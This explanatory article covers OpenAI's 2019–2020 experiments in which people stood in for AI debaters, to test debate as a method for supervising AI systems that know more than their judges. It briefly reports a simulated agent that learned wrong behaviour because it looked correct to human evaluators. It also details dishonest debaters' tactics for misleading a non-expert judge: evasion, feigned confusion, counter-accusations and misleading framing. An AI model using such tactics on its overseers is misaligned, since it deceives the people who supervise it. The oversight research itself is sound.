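# OpenAI's human debate experiments of 2019 and 2020

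## Why OpenAI used people to test debate between AI systems

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human overseers. Two copies of a system defend rival answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI tested the method with people in place of the AI systems. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and argued truthfully throughout, while a dishonest debater defended a worse answer using any tactic the rules allowed. A judge who knew less physics than either debater chose between them. The team was looking for rules under which the honest debater reliably wins. It found a series of dishonest tactics and changed the rules to counter most of them, but when it stopped in December 2020 there was still one it could not counter.

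### The supervision problem

A common way to train an AI system is to have people judge which of its behaviours is better, then adjust the system to produce behaviour they rate more highly. This works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Writeup*, their account of the first experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the case where people can't to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and basing the pay on how good the answers look to a layperson. A plausible wrong answer then earns as much as a right one, and it may earn more if the truth is hard to believe. The physicist has no financial reason to do careful work that the layperson can't see. An AI system better at physics than the people judging it would be in the same position.

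The problem had already appeared on a small scale. An OpenAI system acting in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked correct in the two-dimensional video clips that human evaluators watched.

The comparison also suggested a way to do research without an advanced AI system, by testing whether laypeople can get good answers out of human experts. If laypeople can find an arrangement that does this reliably, developers could use a similar one to train machines. If they can't, that is a bad sign for supervising a system whose expertise goes beyond any human's.

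### The 2018 proposal

One fix is to hire a second physicist to criticise the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed roughly this for AI systems. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses.

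Both debaters can be copies of the same model, so that neither is much stronger than the other. The model improves by playing against itself, as programs had already done in Go and chess. The judge's verdict is the training signal. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts and replace them in most debates. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, and that answer should be one it could defend.

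In this scheme the debaters choose what to defend, and both may give the same answer. But for experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well should end up honest. The OpenAI team kept this arrangement in its later work with people.

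Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They did not claim to have shown this in general. They believed experiments were needed to find out whether it holds in a given setting.

Irving and colleagues' running example is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The beaches and the summer weather in Alaska never come up, since each debater has picked the line of argument it thinks strongest. A debater who drops the passport point and proposes Hawaii instead has in effect conceded. A debater can also win by showing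 one flaw in the opponent's case. In competitive debating among people, by contrast, a speaker loses credit for leaving any argument unanswered, and Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might find their rule unintuitive.

### How one path can test a whole argument

The one-flaw rule makes sense once an argument is laid out as a tree. Subclaims support the claim at the top, further subclaims support those, and so on down to the leaves, which are claims small enough for the judge to decide directly.

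Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dishonest debater says nine, and has to support that figure with smaller counts. With every branch filled in, the argument could look like this:

- There are 9 primes up to 20. (False: there are 8.)
  - There are 5 primes up to 10. (False: there are 4.)
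    - There are 3 primes up to 5. (True.)
    - There are 2 primes from 6 to 10. (False: there is only 7.)
  - There are 4 primes from 11 to 20. (True.)

The smaller counts must add up to the larger one, or the honest debater can point to the bad sum. If they do add up but the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, so the honest debater challenges the count up to 10. The dishonest debater has to split that count as well, and the honest debater then challenges the count from 6 to 10. The dispute is now about five numbers, and the judge can settle it by hand without looking at the range from 11 to 20.

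The same procedure can support a true claim. Suppose a debater who is good at finding errors follows the branch that seems most likely to contain one, and the leaf at the end is sound. The judge then has reason to believe that the tree contains no errors. Elizabeth Barnes, one of the OpenAI researchers, described debate this way in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), saying that one debater has a tree in mind and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf.

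The saving grows quickly with the size of the argument. Each challenge halves the range in dispute, so about 20 challenges reduce a million numbers to one. But the challenger must know which half is false. In a tree of that size with a single false leaf, a challenger who picked branches at random would reach the error about once in a million debates.

### What the theory promised

Irving and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, that takes in a statement and returns true or false. *H* runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They then asked which questions such a judge can decide correctly as the number of debate moves increases.

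With no debaters, the judge computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q* and can handle only the problems that a fast algorithm can solve unaided. Complexity theorists call this class P. If one debater may offer a piece of evidence *x*, the answer is yes whenever

∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*),

meaning that there is some *x* that makes the judge say true. This is the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have "yes" answers that are easy to check. A second debater, who tries to make the judge say false, adds a reply *y*:

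∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

The first debater needs an opening that holds up against every possible reply. More rounds add more alternations between "there is a move" and "for every reply". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the problems that debate can decide form the class PSPACE, which contains the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with their size, however long the computation takes.

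The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge such that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof is only a few lines long because it relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be described as a game of alternating moves. For example, counting the primes below 2<sup>*n*</sup> by checking each number takes exponential work, but in a debate the judge only has to follow roughly *n* challenges, do some addition and subtraction, and test one number. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE, as is running a deterministic physical simulation for an exponential number of steps, provided each state is small enough to write down. So a judge who can check only small steps could, in theory, reward right answers to questions whose full justification is far too long to read.

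The result is strong, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that never misreads a step. Irving and colleagues say that the complexity results are analogies and that they don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The assumption about the debaters turned out to matter most. In *Debate update*, the project's final report, Barnes and Christiano concede that the hope they had based on that assumption was too optimistic.

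The 2018 paper had a theorem but little experimental evidence. In its one formal experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a neural network, could not see. One program named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When six pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. But pixels, unlike statements, leave no room for evasion or ambiguity, and no person had to follow an argument, so the experiment did not show whether people can judge debates in ordinary language.

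### Why debate was easier to try with people

OpenAI researchers also proposed a related training method, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). In this method, a person answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to copies of a model. For the vacation question, the subquestions might be which climates the traveller likes, what the flights cost and whether the passport is ready. First a model learns to imitate a person answering small questions. Then a person works with several copies of that model on a larger question, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. Each repetition adds another layer of delegation for a single model to imitate. Christiano and colleagues reported that the method learned complex behaviour efficiently, though only on algorithmic tasks.

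Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and in the idealised theory both methods can solve problems in PSPACE. Debate is easier to test with people, however, because it needs fewer of them. In amplification, each person must answer a subquestion without knowing the rest of the tree of questions, so Barnes told Filan that a tree with 30 nodes would need 30 people. A debate follows one path down the tree, so two debaters and a judge are enough. Ought, a separate research organisation, was nevertheless running amplification experiments, using teams of people to break questions up and reassemble the answers.

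*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), published on 19 February 2019 in the online machine learning journal Distill, made the case for human experiments, pointing out that much of the uncertainty about debate concerns people rather than machines. Irving and Askell suspected that debate magnifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debaters would do best by being helpful if the judge follows arguments well and gives up a bias when someone exposes it, but by exploiting the judge's existing beliefs if the judge accepts whatever confirms them. Irving and Askell guessed that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, but they said that this was only an intuition and that they did not know which side most people fall on.

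AI systems in 2019 were far from able to hold such debates in ordinary language. Rather than wait, Irving and Askell proposed using people in place of the AI debaters. This was a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a person plays the part of a machine. The experiments would try to answer one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

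It is hard to test whether honest debaters win, because the result depends on how well the dishonest ones lie. If an experimenter picks debaters at random and the honest ones win, more practised liars might still have beaten them. An informative experiment therefore needs people who are good at deception and want to succeed at it. Even then, nobody can be sure that a better dishonest strategy doesn't exist.

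Choosing suitable questions is also difficult. The experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check some facts. The debate must be too short for a complete proof, because otherwise the opponent would have nothing to contribute. The honest side must not win through "tells", such as a liar's tone of voice or slow replies, which an AI system might not show.

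Irving and Askell had run into some of these difficulties. In one informal game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People find it hard to invent details quickly, so the honest player would win for a reason unrelated to AI. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and never corrected it. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the next debate. Their main lesson was that the structure of the debate matters a great deal, and the OpenAI team then spent most of its effort on structure.

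### The team and the timetable

In *AI safety needs social scientists*, a short companion post on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell announced that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it. In the third and fourth quarters of 2019, a team called "Reflection-Humans" did the work that Barnes and colleagues describe. The four main researchers were Barnes, who had previously been research assistant to the chief scientist of DeepMind, another AI laboratory; Paul Christiano, who had come up with iterated amplification; Geoffrey Irving, who had come up with debate; and Long Ouyang. Paid contractors also took part in the debates.

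Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team did. People pretended to be the models and played to win, and the team watched what went wrong and then changed the rules. The write-up came out in early 2020, no later than 12 February, when a newsletter on AI alignment linked to it. By then the rules included cross-examination, a way of questioning a debater about an earlier statement.

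On 19 August 2020, Barnes published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* to find more skilled dishonest debaters. She asked for volunteers who were good at physics, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win under the current rules. She also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

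The final update, published on 23 December 2020, lists only Barnes and Christiano as the researchers, with substantial help from William Saunders and Joe Collman. Saunders built the web interface then in use, and Collman helped develop the structured rules. The update lists Irving among those who gave feedback on drafts. By the time Filan published his interview in April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate, and Christiano had left OpenAI and was starting his own research organisation.

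## The questions, the participants and the standard for success

### The first design

The team began in 2019 with a fairly conventional experiment. Two debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words, with few other rules. The researchers planned to collect a large number of verdicts by showing the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

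Barnes and colleagues meant to compare the accuracy of those verdicts with two baselines. The easier one to beat was the judges' accuracy before they had seen any information, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation for either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

A judge who reads a single explanation sees no objections to it. If half the explanations defend the right answer and judges believe whatever they read, they will be right 50% of the time. If they reject some of the bad explanations, they might reach 65%. A debate takes more effort than an explanation, so it is worth holding only if the second debater's objections raise accuracy further.

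The team gave up this plan partly because it was hard to get good data from Mechanical Turk. Workers tried to finish each task as fast as possible, and screening for clever ones did not solve the problem. If a judge has only skimmed the transcript, a wrong verdict is weak evidence about debate. The researchers also thought judges and debaters might need more contact. Irving and Askell had already seen a debate fail because a layperson misunderstood the question and the honest debater didn't realize it.

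So the team switched to better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, which suggested that careless reading and lack of contact weren't the only problems. Barnes and colleagues don't say how many of these debates they ran or how often the judges chose wrongly, so this is an impression from practice, not a measured rate. Still, the team began to suspect the format instead of the judges, because the honest debater is supposed to be able to direct attention to the flaw in a dishonest argument, and in these free-text debates the dishonest debater often evaded attempts to do this.

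### The 90% target

The failure also changed the standard for success. Barnes and colleagues now wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, as it does in the theory. If debate raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 65%, it would beat a baseline, but the dishonest debater would still win about a third of the time, and a more practised liar might win more often.

Their new target was therefore for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage. Neither of the project's two write-ups reports a success rate to compare with this target.

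Barnes and colleagues point out that, in principle, honesty is the best way to play if judges prefer it more than half the time against every possible dishonest strategy. But no experiment can try every strategy, and dishonest debaters would have to improve much more to overturn a win rate above 90% than one of 55%.

The high standard also made testing faster. By the usual statistical conventions, telling 65% accuracy apart from 60% takes roughly 1,500 verdicts in each condition. Detecting that a rule set falls well short of 90% takes far fewer. If the honest side really wins 90% of its debates, it will lose four or more of the first ten only about once in 80 tries, so a handful of early losses is reason enough to stop and change the rules.

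The team could still find failures easily, so it saw no need yet for a large outside pool of judges and debaters. From the last quarter of 2019, it mostly tested the rules internally. In one physics debate, Barnes argued both sides.

The researchers then worked in a cycle. They ran debates under the current rules and checked whether the honest side won reliably. If it did, they would look harder for weaknesses in the rules by holding more debates, choosing harder questions, asking people inside and outside the team to attack the rules, or offering a bounty. If the honest side lost, they tried to identify why, using practical examples or theory. They then designed a rule to counter the problem without obviously creating a new one, and worked it into a format that people could use.

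The researchers thought this cycle could end in two ways. They might find a structure that worked on the hardest questions and against the most devious strategies anyone could think of, or they might find a problem that showed why debate can't work for some class of questions. A less satisfying version of the second outcome would be finding a single question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won.

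Success would have been harder to interpret than failure. If a person can find a winning dishonest strategy, a more capable AI system presumably can too. But if people fail to find one, an AI system might still find one, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that they might remain unsure whether a good result would carry over to superhuman debaters. Barnes later told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance on this point. She hoped for at least some principled arguments that particular rules exclude whole classes of strategies, which would be better than knowing only that people had tried and failed to break the rules.

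### From reading questions to physics puzzles

The early trials covered several subjects. In one task, the debaters answered questions about a text that they could read in full, while the judge saw only limited quotes. This made the debaters better informed than the judge without any special training. Barnes and colleagues describe the task in one sentence and give no results for it.

Barnes and colleagues chose physics instead for several reasons, one being that physics questions involve concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. In the reading task, a judge can usually understand a quote and lacks only the rest of the text, much as the judge in the 2018 digit experiment lacked the rest of the pixels. In a physics debate, the judge may have all the relevant facts and still not understand what they imply. People overseeing an AI system with superhuman expertise would often be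 in that position, so the researchers thought debate would have to work under those conditions.

The puzzles came from Epstein's *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems in areas from mechanics to relativity that require a careful grasp of concepts and little calculation. Epstein explains in the preface that he chose most of them because the answers are counterintuitive. This makes them a demanding test of debate, because the judge's first guess is likely to be wrong and the dishonest debater can often defend the answer that the judge already finds natural.

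Even so, many puzzles were unsuitable. Barnes and colleagues wanted a question to have six properties:

- Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while debaters reliably get it right. Otherwise a correct verdict wouldn't show that the debate had helped.
- The experimenters understand it fairly well, so that they can follow which claims are false and how the parts of each argument fit together. They can manage this even when judges can't, because they have time to study the answer.
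- No simple argument settles it. Some hard questions need only one insight, but the team was more interested in those that require several strands of reasoning.
- It needs little formal mathematics. The team was already fairly confident that debate works there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.
- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because someone has observed what happens.
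- One answer is clearly right to anyone who understands the problem.

A question about slinkies, the coiled toy springs, failed the requirement about understanding. Videos show beyond doubt what the springs do, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could only say that the answer was known from observation, which would leave no chain of subclaims for an opponent to attack or a judge to check. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work on such questions, so they avoided them. This made the experiments easier to interpret but excluded much of what experts know, since people often trust a method because it has worked before and can't say why it works.

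Several other promising questions turned out to have more than one defensible answer. When the researchers looked for the dishonest side's best argument, they found that the question's wording was incomplete and that the supposedly wrong answer was fairly reasonable. They hoped to make most of these questions usable by changing the setup.

Among the remaining questions, the researchers looked for the easiest ones on which debate should have worked but didn't, because it is easier to find out why a debate failed when the question is simple.

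### The ice cube with an air bubble

One of the team's puzzles concerns an ice cube floating in water with a large air bubble inside the ice. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same when floating ice melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the melted ice weighs the same as the ice did, so it fills the space that the ice had taken up below the surface. Physics Van's *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007), an answer on a University of Illinois question site, gives this explanation for ordinary ice.

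A bubble makes the cube larger but adds almost no weight. A solid cube of 92 grams of ice has a volume of about 100 cubic centimetres. It displaces 92 cubic centimetres of water, and the other 8 stand above the surface. With a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres, the cube's volume is 120. It still weighs 92 grams, so it displaces the same 92 cubic centimetres, and 28 now stand above the surface. In both cases the ice melts into 92 cubic centimetres of water, the same volume it displaced, so the water level doesn't change.

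The tutoring company BYJU'S gives the same argument in symbols for an almost identical question. Let *V* be the volume of the whole cube, *V*′ the volume of the bubble, and ρ<sub>i</sub> and ρ<sub>w</sub> the densities of ice and water. The floating cube displaces a volume of water equal to

(*V* − *V*′)ρ<sub>i</sub> / ρ<sub>w</sub>,

and the melted ice has the same volume.

*Thinking Physics* has a more elaborate version, which neorich, a reader of the book, summarised on Physics Forums. Three baths are full to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water, and one an iron railway spike. When the icebergs melt, the water level drops in the bath with the spike and stays the same in the other two. While the ice holds up the spike, the spike displaces its own weight of water. Once it sinks, it displaces only its own volume,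 about an eighth as much, because iron is nearly eight times as dense as water.

The book's argument for the air bubble needs no calculation. Moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg doesn't change the weight, so the water level stays the same. Popping the bubble also leaves the level unchanged, and what remains is an ordinary iceberg.

This did not convince neorich, who objected that air has weight, so the air in the bubble should push the iceberg down a little and displace extra water. When the ice melts, the air escapes and the water level should drop. For the ice cube in the example above, the air weighs about 0.02 grams, so the predicted drop is tiny, but the logic seems sound.

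The objection leaves out the air outside. Air buoys objects up slightly, with a force equal to the weight of the air they displace. The bubble leaves an extra 20 cubic centimetres of the cube above the water, where it displaces 20 cubic centimetres of outside air. If the air inside and outside has the same density, the extra weight and the extra lift cancel. If the air inside is denser, neorich is right, but the difference is tiny. Physics Van adds a separate correction for the melting ice, which cools the water and makes it shrink, so the level goes down "just a bit".

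These complications help explain why a question with a three-line answer was useful to the team. Barnes told Filan that the iceberg puzzle was "deceptively tricky" and that people got very confused about it. The proof is short for anyone who already accepts that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. A judge who doesn't know that principle has to be persuaded of it while another debater argues just as confidently that the water level changes. The dishonest debater can also cite effects that are real but too small to matter, and a layperson can't easily tell how small they are.

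### The arrangements in 2020

The team was ready to have outsiders attack its rules by August 2020, about six months after the write-up, which LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)* dates to 5 February. In her recruitment notice, Barnes said she wanted them to test the claim that the person with the better answer should win, provided they understand why it is better and have practised the honest strategy "a bit". The question set now consisted mostly of a few of the harder problems from the opening sections of *Thinking Physics* and a few puzzles and paradoxes in probability and statistics.

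Barnes ideally wanted about 40 hours or more from each paid honest debater, though some of that time presumably went on the debates themselves rather than on practice. Training mattered because an untrained honest debater might lose through inexperience. A loss by someone who knows both the physics and the format is better evidence of a flaw in the format.

Barnes wanted the recruits on the dishonest side to be adversarial during a debate but to cooperate outside it by helping work out the rules of the test. She planned to start with only a few, because she expected the pilot to expose faults in the experimental setup unrelated to debate itself. If the team fixed those and still found no serious weakness in the debate rules, it would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

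The notice offered the dishonest recruits no pay at first, though Barnes asked to hear from people who would take part only for pay or prizes. Without pay, the recruits' main incentive was their belief that the rules could be beaten.

The experiments seem to have relied on a small group of regular participants rather than a large sample of debaters. The acknowledgements in the two write-ups name eleven people who took part in debates or experiments, apart from the researchers and their main helpers. The lists are not complete, and one person, Chris Painter, appears in both.

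The judges came from online platforms. Barnes mentioned Mechanical Turk in the recruitment notice and in her interview with Filan, but in the December 2020 update she and Christiano describe using workers from Positly, another service for recruiting research participants. The team may have used both services at different times.

Barnes and Christiano report that the Positly workers also judged poorly, at least partly because some were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The team therefore gave candidates a short test of attention and critical reasoning, and a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate questions. To become a judge, a person had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics question wrong.

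The second condition helped exclude judges who knew too much physics. Someone who reasons well and has studied physics might solve the puzzle without the debaters' help, and a correct verdict would then not show whether debate had helped. But a single mistake was enough to meet the condition, so it made expert judges less likely without guaranteeing that every judge would find a given puzzle hard.

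The selected judges had five minutes to decide the final round of a debate. The original target was ten minutes to read the debate and reach a verdict. The later rules narrowed the dispute each round, so by the end a judge had a much smaller claim to consider.

Screening could not help with ambiguous puzzles. Sometimes even the debaters were unsure which answer was right, because they did not know which assumptions the puzzle allowed. A longer statement of the puzzle might still leave gaps, and Barnes and Christiano did not want the debates to turn into arguments about definitions. They thought the ambiguity was mostly a by-product of the experimental setup.

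They solved this by adding another participant, the question-definer, whose answers about the meaning of the puzzle were final. If a debater asked whether to count the weight of the air in the ice cube, for example, the question-definer could tell them to ignore it. This person could read other problems from the same set to learn what simplifications the author usually made.

Barnes and Christiano did not let the question-definer see the debate or the answer to the puzzle, and they wanted someone with no more physics ability than a judge. A definer who knew the answer might interpret the wording in a way that favoured it, and one who could follow the debate might end up taking sides. The definer had authority only over the wording of the puzzle, so the debaters could still be as vague as they liked in their own arguments.

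## Free-text debates and the move to structured rounds

In the free-text debates of 2019, the honest debater often couldn't keep the dispute focused on the flaw in a dishonest argument. Barnes and colleagues report that both sides tended to restate the most persuasive part of their own case instead of narrowing down their disagreement. If honest debaters could reliably keep the focus on a flaw, dishonest ones would have to avoid every claim that looks clearly false on close inspection, which would make a wrong answer hard to defend.

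### How dishonest debaters avoided the point

The simplest tactic was to ignore a question. No rule required debaters to answer, and judges found it hard to track which questions and objections had been answered. A debater could also pretend to misunderstand a question or say that it was too vague to answer. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater could also insist that the real problem lay in the opponent's argument, or pretend that the opponent's criticism was about something else.

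Barnes and colleagues quote an exchange about icebergs that combines several of these tactics. The debaters had just agreed on a point, apparently that the water level stays the same when ordinary floating ice melts. The honest debater then asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, however its density varied from place to place.

This put the dishonest debater in a difficult position. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, so answering yes would leave little argument for a change in the water level. If the debater answered no, they would be claiming that it matters where the weight sits inside a floating object. An opponent can refute that quickly, because the object displaces its own weight of water wherever that weight sits.

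The dishonest debater said neither, and instead asked what it meant for the density to vary and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The debater also raised a new question, asking why the honest debater had given the same answer for "A" and "W" when their densities were different. (The letters probably stand for the icebergs containing air and water.) According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending to be confused to stall, and added the new question to try to take control of the debate.

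Both questions are easy for someone who knows the physics. As long as the ice floats, its overall density doesn't affect the result, and the two icebergs get the same answer for the same reason. But a judge who doesn't know this sees a debater asking for a definition, as a careful physicist might. The honest debater then has 350 characters to clarify the original question, deal with the new one and still press for a reply.

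A dishonest debater can force a draw by being evasive, without persuading the judge of anything. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about this as much as about dishonest debaters winning, because debates that keep ending in draws are useless.

A dishonest debater could also mislead the judge while answering every question, by dividing up the problem in the wrong way and then making only true claims within that division. In the ice cube puzzle, for example, someone arguing that the water level falls could point out that the cube takes up 120 cubic centimetres, including its bubble. When the cube melts, the air escapes and leaves only 92 cubic centimetres of water, so it seems that the level must fall. An opponent looking for a false statement won't find one, because the mistake is in comparing the meltwater with the whole cube instead of the part below the surface, which is also 92 cubic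 centimetres.

Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go better when the honest debater set the framework by building an argument than when the honest debater could only attack a compelling case made by the dishonest one. The Alignment Newsletter's February 2020 summary of the write-up connects this to speaking order: a dishonest debater who went first could lay down a wrong framework and fill it in with true claims, and the honest debater then found it hard to rebut.

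In their later update, Barnes and Christiano list misleading implications as a separate problem from evasiveness. Making debaters focus on one claim at a time stops them from changing the subject, but it doesn't help when every claim is true and only the conclusion is wrong. The honest debater also needs a way to object that the claims don't support the conclusion.

### Why a more attentive judge would not be enough

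Filan asked Barnes whether people needed more structure only because the text was hard to follow, and whether a smarter judge would notice that the honest debater had pointed out a real flaw.

Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental. She asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists discuss a problem he didn't understand at all, each claiming that the other's argument was flawed. He couldn't work out which claim to pursue by studying their words closely, because the answer would depend on physics he didn't know.

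In the ice cube debate, the honest debater might say that the opponent has compared the wrong volumes. The dishonest debater might reply that the honest one has forgotten the weight of the air. Only the objection about volumes matters, but someone who knows no physics might well find the point about air more impressive because it sounds like something only an expert would think of.

An attentive judge could still penalise a debater who ignored questions outright. But the dishonest debater could respond to every criticism with a counter-accusation, and the judge would then have to choose which accusation to follow up. Barnes said this choice would be a guess every time. If each guess is a coin toss between a real error and an invented one, the judge picks the real error five times in a row in only about one in 32 debates.

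The debaters, however, do know which error is real. Barnes concluded that their knowledge should determine where the debate goes. The 2019 rules tried to use that knowledge by making each debater decide which objections to contest, and later rules went further by charging debaters for the right to choose the next topic.

### Making the two sides symmetrical

Barnes and colleagues considered formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance and several recursive structures. They also wanted to remove advantages unrelated to who was right.

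Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a worry based on policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities. Attack and defence are known to be unequal in that format, as are building a case and tearing one down. An imbalance in either direction could hurt honesty. If attacking is easier, a debater can win by criticising everything and proposing nothing, and enough criticism may make even a sound argument look bad. If building is easier, whoever sets the framework has the advantage, and the team thought it had seen this in its own debates.

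The researchers also worried about speaking order. The first speaker can frame the question, and the last can make a claim that nobody gets to answer. Either advantage might let a dishonest debater win, or help an honest one win and make the rules look better than they were.

The team therefore adopted three requirements:

- Both debaters move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's move before making their own.
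- Both make a constructive argument for their own position.
- Both get to attack the other's argument.

Under these requirements, the judge can always compare an honest account of the problem with a misleading one. The dishonest debater also has to make claims that the honest debater can attack, instead of only criticizing.

### The 2019 rules, step by step

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge will eventually have to decide whether the claim and objection together are more accurate and helpful than the claim on its own. A round has four steps:

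1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of 2 to 4 claims in support of their position. The position and the supporting claims together can take up at most 250 characters, or roughly 40 words.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can make any number of objections, as long as the total stays within another 250 characters. An objection can be to a particular claim or to the overall structure of the argument.
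3. Each debater either concedes or challenges each objection to their argument. If they concede it, it becomes part of their argument. If they challenge it, they accept that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of a new round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.

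Step 4 is recursive, with a depth limit that caps the number of rounds. The recursion stops when it reaches that limit or when the debaters have conceded every objection. The judge's verdict on the final round then decides the debate, and the judge looks at earlier rounds only for context.

Two additions helped debaters cope with the tight limits. They could number a piece of text and refer to it by that number later, and the judge could trust that the number stood for exactly that text. They could also use a turn to cross-examine the opponent about an earlier statement instead of making an argument.

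The limits also kept the judge's reading short. In a full round, the two arguments and two sets of objections come to at most 1,000 characters, so three rounds are about 500 words. A judge can read that in a few minutes and spend the rest of the ten minutes allowed thinking about the last dispute.

This structure prevents most of the free-text evasions. If the honest debater in the uneven-ice exchange had objected that the level stays the same however the density varies, the dishonest debater would have had to concede or challenge that objection. They could still have raised their own objection, but this would not have removed the honest debater's. The honest debater could respond to a misleading framework by objecting to the structure of the argument, and a later version of the rules added a separate question for this purpose.

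The rules didn't settle who should choose the dispute for the next round when the debaters had challenged several objections. To be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. If the honest debater still wins under this arrangement, they should also win under a fairer one. In theory, the choice shouldn't help a wrong answer win, because an honest debater who raises only valid objections and challenges only invalid ones is on the right side of every available dispute. In practice, the dishonest debater can choose the dispute in which the truth is hardest to explain, or one that is unlikely to be productive.

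It is less certain that judging an argument in small pieces produces good verdicts. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter describes a related experiment by Ought, which was running amplification experiments with people. One player, honest in half the trials and dishonest in the rest, made a claim about a movie review and supported it with quotes and, in some trials, a tree of subclaims. The opponent chose quotes to refute the claims. A separate judge assessed each claim, and if any judge found a claim invalid, the top claim counted as false.

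Without subclaims, Ought's judges did about as well as chance. Accuracy was 65% with one level of subclaims and 69% with two, though the researchers reached these figures by tuning their settings after the fact. Some false claims survived because the opponent needed more quotes than the limit allowed to refute them. Other errors occurred because a single step was still too complex for its judge. The percentages don't apply to OpenAI's debates, because Ought's judges assessed every claim while the OpenAI team followed one path chosen by a debater. But a 250-character limit could cause the same two kinds of error.

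### Counting the primes under these rules

Barnes and colleagues demonstrate the rules with the prime-counting dispute, which takes three rounds:

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Numbers in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 20 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 10 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 | 5 |

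Suppose the dishonest debater again supports the total with counts of 5 and 4 in the first round, and the honest debater objects to the 5. If the dishonest debater concedes the objection, the two counts are both 4, which add up to 8, not 9. So the dishonest debater has to challenge the objection, and the count up to 10 becomes the subject of the second round.

There, the dishonest debater claims that there are 2 primes between 5 and 10. The claim would be true if the range included 5, but the dishonest debater has said in cross-examination that it covers only numbers above 5. The honest debater objects, and the dispute moves to the third round. No challenged objections remain after that, so the judge checks the five numbers, and the honest debater wins the round and therefore the debate.

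The dishonest debater might try to avoid this by choosing the next topic. Suppose the honest debater has correctly counted 4 primes from 11 to 20. The dishonest debater objects that there are 5, the honest debater challenges this, and the dishonest debater picks that dispute for the next round. Now the dishonest debater has to explain where the 5 primes are, perhaps by claiming 3 from 11 to 15 and 2 from 16 to 20. But there are only 2 primes from 11 to 15, namely 11 and 13, so the error is still there after the change of topic.

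A counting question is much easier for the honest debater than a physics question, because each count is right or wrong, the parts must add up exactly to the whole, and both debaters can immediately spot the false count. The example shows how the rules are meant to work, but it isn't evidence that they work on an argument about buoyancy.

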